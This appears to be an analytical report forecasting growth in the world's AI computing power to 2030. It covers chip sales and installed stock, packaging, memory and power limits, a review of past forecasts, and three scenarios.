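*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers also rose 2.5-fold a year. Both the number of chips in them and the speed of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year.

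### From chips sold to chips in use

Sales add to a stock of chips, and the stock is what determines how much AI the world can run. If yearly sales have grown by a steady factor g for several years, then:

total sold to date = sales in the latest year ÷ (1 − 1/g)

At g = 2.5, the total is 1.67 times the latest year's sales, so 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. The stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise by 60% the following year, because the world would add as much computing power as it had the year before.

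Some of the chips designers have sold are not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia can record a sale when a chip goes to a server maker, well before the cloud company receives the finished machine.

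Old chips also go out of use. Nobody publishes how many, so the best evidence on lifetimes is how long chips remain good enough for the most demanding work. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For all notable models, which are mostly smaller, the median was closer to two years. Chips probably last physically longer than these figures, because a chip that no longer trains frontier models can still run models that answer users' questions, and the four-year-old H100 was renting in late 2026 for about as much as in 2023.

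If every chip left service after L years, the share of computing power retired would be g^(−L).

| Yearly growth in sales | Retired after 3 years | Retired after 4 years | Retired after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.8-fold | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.4-fold | 36% | 26% | 13% |

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which is reasonable at present growth rates. The omission would matter much more if growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year. If chips have a fixed lifetime, retirement reduces the stock but does not change its long-run growth rate.

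How long chips stay in use also depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Owners keep old chips running while chips are scarce. If electricity becomes the tighter limit, they have a reason to replace old chips early, because Rubin chips can perform about 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations as H100s with the same total rated power.

### Forecasting from spending

One way to forecast new capacity is to project how much buyers will spend and how much computing power each dollar will buy:

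growth in capacity added = growth in spending × growth in speed per dollar

Epoch AI's January data include estimated prices, so we can separate growth in spending from growth in computing power per dollar. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $20 billion to $51 billion, or 1.87-fold a year. The computing power bought per dollar rose 1.40-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.6-fold annual growth in the computing power bought. For the slightly lower rate of 2.5-fold, a convenient split is 1.8 for spending and 1.4 for computing power per dollar.

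Other evidence gives similar or slightly lower results. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown 70% a year and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, those rates imply growth by a factor of only 2.2 a year, yet the stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from the switch to Blackwell and from Google's and Amazon's cheaper custom chips. For 2027, the Nvidia and Broadcom forecasts mentioned earlier imply that the two companies' combined AI revenue will grow by nearly 80%, which supports a spending factor of 1.8 for one more year.

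Small differences in the yearly growth rate lead to large differences by 2030. Over four years, yearly sales would grow 23-fold if they multiplied by 2.2 each year, 39-fold at 2.5 and 61-fold at 2.8.

This method works badly in a shortage. When factories are at full capacity, extra spending raises prices before it raises output, as it did for memory and rented GPUs in 2026. A forecast for the next two years therefore also needs an estimate of how much suppliers can make.

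### Forecasting from the scarcest component

The other method starts from whichever of logic dies, memory, packaging and electricity supports the fewest chips. For packaging, the calculation is:

capacity added = wafers packaged × working packages per wafer × speed per package

TSMC has been raising its plans for CoWoS. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese trade report, says the company first planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, and that optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. The table uses the more cautious schedule given earlier (130,000 at the end of 2026, 200,000 a year later and 260,000 in 2028), with capacity rising evenly through each year. The computing power added in 2026 is Epoch AI's forecast of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, divided by Nvidia's share of about 69%.

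| Year | Average CoWoS wafers per month | Capacity added (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | 14 million | 22 |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 33 million | 28 |
| 2027 | 165,000 | 83 million, if the trend continues | 42 needed |
| 2028 | 230,000 | 206 million, if the trend continues | 75 needed |

If each wafer supported the same computing power as in 2026, TSMC's packaging could add only about 54 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 76 million in 2028. Any computing power beyond that would have to come from faster chips.

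Forecasts can easily overstate the supply of computing power by counting a new chip's higher speed but not its larger package. A B200 is 2.27 times as fast as an H100, but its package is larger, so a wafer holds about 17 of them instead of 30. A wafer of B200s therefore provides the computing power of about 39 H100s, only 1.3 times as much as a wafer of H100s. A forecaster who applied the B200's full speed advantage but still assumed 30 packages per wafer would get 68, which is 76% too high. A future package with twice as many dies and memory stacks would be twice as fast, but half as many would fit on a wafer, so the same packaging capacity would support no more computing power.

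Rubin is different because most of its gain comes from faster arithmetic in roughly the same area. If its package is the size of a B200's, a wafer of Rubins provides about 150 H100-equivalents. The average AI chip sold in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. With 1.65 times as many packages in 2027, that average would have to reach 3.8 to keep capacity growing 2.5-fold. It would if one chip in five were a Rubin and the others stayed the same. This seems achievable, since Nvidia makes over half of all AI chips and already ships Rubin in volume. Sustaining that growth in 2028 would require about two chips in three to be as fast as Rubin. These figures apply only to 8-bit work; at 16 bits, the same shift in 2027 would raise new capacity only about 1.85-fold.

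The plan could still be delayed. Chen reports that in July TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its 2027 orders among equipment makers, who worried about delivering on time.

Memory will probably stay scarce for longer than packaging. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. It estimates that HBM sales were $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The Bernstein and Counterpoint figures used earlier put them at about $20 billion a year later, though part of that increase may come from higher prices. Rubin makes this supply go further because it uses 33 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, compared with about 115 for a GB300. But its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the GB300's, so the number of users it can serve will probably increase by less than its 8-bit speed does.

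Electricity may be the hardest of these to expand quickly. If AI's power requirement keeps growing about 1.8-fold a year, from roughly 50 gigawatts at the end of 2026, data centres will need another 40 gigawatts in 2027. That is well above the 28 gigawatts that Gartner expected data centres of every kind to add in 2026. Individual sites have expanded fast enough so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. It is less clear that grids can support hundreds of such sites.

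### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In the 2024 Epoch AI study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues examined whether power, chips, training data and delays inside data centres would stop developers from training ever larger models. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest limit. They expected GPU production to grow 30% to 100% a year, leaving about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) for a single training run. They also expected the largest single data-centre campuses to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

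AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, supports a fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from the same month, extended its own trend to project that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

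The table compares these forecasts with what had happened by late 2026. Where a forecast gives no figure for 2026, the second column shows one calculated from the forecast's growth rate.

| Forecast | Projection for 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 3.3-fold trend, continued for a year | 10.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter from Nvidia and Google | about 8 million |
| AI 2027 | 41 million H100-equivalents in the world | 53 million sold, about 42 million installed |
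| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | leading system equal to 0.9 million H100s | about 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 30–100% yearly growth in GPU production | about 72%, measured by CoWoS packages since 2023 |
| Older CoWoS forecasts collected by Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month | about 130,000 |

Continuing the January trend would have given a result about 30% too high, although Epoch AI presented it as a description of past growth, not a forecast. AI 2027's total has been close, especially when compared with installed chips. That is weak evidence about its more striking predictions, such as a leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power, because those depend far more on algorithms than on the number of chips.

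The 2024 study's range for chip production has held up well. Its forecast for single sites was too low. The largest site reached 1 gigawatt four years earlier than forecast and would pass 5 gigawatts in late 2028 at the current rate of growth.

Supply forecasts have tended to be too low because TSMC and ASML expanded their plans when orders arrived. TechNews reports that the investment bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast for CoWoS from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in one revision. Supply could therefore exceed published capacity plans in 2028, but this is less likely in 2027 because there is little time left to order equipment. Forecasts that extend a trend line tend to be too high if the line starts in an exceptional year.

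In a May 2026 article on frontier labs, Epoch AI predicted that the world's computing power would again grow about threefold in 2026, based on a range of two- to threefold. The latest measured growth over a year is 2.6-fold.

A newer kind of forecast estimates how much work the chips could do. A report by Jason Li, summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, uses expected memory supply to estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. This range is so wide that even a good forecast of chip supply leaves the amount of AI work very uncertain.

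### How long growth can continue

Money will probably limit the growth of computing power before physics does. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If investment grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion in 2030, more than 8% of world output even if the world economy grew steadily. Similarly, the 230 gigawatts that the trend would add in 2030 would cost nearly $9 trillion to build, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Investment on this scale is hard to imagine unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

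The largest cloud companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own earnings alone. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expansion. Both findings are plausible because a fast-growing company can find outside investors for another year or two. Continuing the trend, however, would require nearly $6 trillion a year by 2029.

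Leading AI developers have outgrown this total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and together OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating computing power by the end of that period. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, their growth would depend almost entirely on how fast the industry could make chips.

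Physical limits on transistors affect the hardware factor of 1.4. In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu modelled the speed of GPUs from their transistor size and number of cores. They predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035 because transistors would be too small to shrink further, and that GPUs would by then perform 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Blackwell's ordinary cores already reach 80 trillion. The prediction does not cover Tensor Cores or shorter number formats, which provided most of the recent gains, but those gains are also running out. If speed per dollar stopped improving, new capacity could grow only as fast as spending.

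Other technologies could eventually replace today's transistors for some work. Optical chips multiply numbers using light, and analogue chips do arithmetic inside the memory that holds a model's weights, which saves the energy of moving them. Both have trouble matching digital precision, and converting signals to and from digital form uses up some of the energy they save. Neither is likely to affect world totals much by 2030, because a new technology also needs factories, software and customers. If chips with ten times the speed per dollar made up 2% of spending that year, they would raise the capacity added by only 18%.

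AI-assisted chip design could affect the supply of computing power sooner. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system could arrange the blocks of a TPU in under six hours, a task that takes engineers months. Other researchers dispute the system's advantage over commercial software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised. Faster design would let companies release new chips more often and adapt them more closely to new models.

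AI would do less to increase the number of chips, because manufacturing them and building new fabs would take as long as before. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the physical parts of scientific research and development to advance less than the digital parts by 2030, and the same is probably true of chipmaking. AI may therefore help most by writing better software for existing chips, a gain that H100-equivalents do not measure.

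### Three scenarios to 2030

All three scenarios start with 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, including 33 million sold that year. They also use the same forecast for 2027, because buyers have already placed many of the orders and suppliers' plans can roughly support 2.5-fold growth.

- **The trend continues.** Spending grows 1.8-fold a year and speed per dollar 1.4-fold until 2030.
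- **Spending stalls.** Spending stays at its 2027 level from 2028 onwards, while speed per dollar still grows 1.4-fold a year.
- **Taiwan stops production for a year.** In 2028 the world adds only a tenth of what it added in 2027. The factories survive, so sales return to their 2027 level in 2029 and then grow 2.5-fold.

The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column shows how much of the total would be more than four years old at the end of 2030.

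| Scenario | Added in 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total sold by end of 2030 | Over four years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 83 | 206 | 516 | 1,290 | 2,150 | 2% |
| Spending stalls | 83 | 116 | 162 | 226 | 640 | 8% |
| Taiwan stops for a year | 83 | 8 | 83 | 206 | 430 | 12% |

The first scenario would need about 525 gigawatts by 2030, slightly more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. It would also need far more packaging capacity than TSMC has announced. Even at 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month, each wafer would have to provide about 165 H100-equivalents in 2029, more than a wafer filled entirely with Rubins would provide. Because of these requirements and the cost, the trend is unlikely to last until 2030.

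If spending stalled, the world would still have 12 times as much computing power as at the end of 2026. If speed per dollar also grew only 26% a year, the rate since 2017 for 16-bit calculations, the total would be 540 million instead of 640 million. A fall in spending would reduce it further. The unsold servers and lower rents reported in November 2026 show how quickly a shortage can ease.

The supply shock mainly delays growth, so sales in 2030 only reach the level that the trend would have produced in 2028. This forecast depends heavily on the factories surviving. If they were destroyed and the rest of the world could add only 8 million H100-equivalents a year, the total in 2030 would be about 160 million. A third of that would be more than four years old, and owners would probably keep nearly all of it running.

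Without a major shock, the most likely outcome is between the first two scenarios. If growth in spending slowed from 80% in 2027 to 50%, 30% and 20% in the following years, the total would reach about 1.15 billion. Even this would require investing more than $4 trillion in 2030, so the total seems more likely to fall short of 1 billion than to reach 2 billion.
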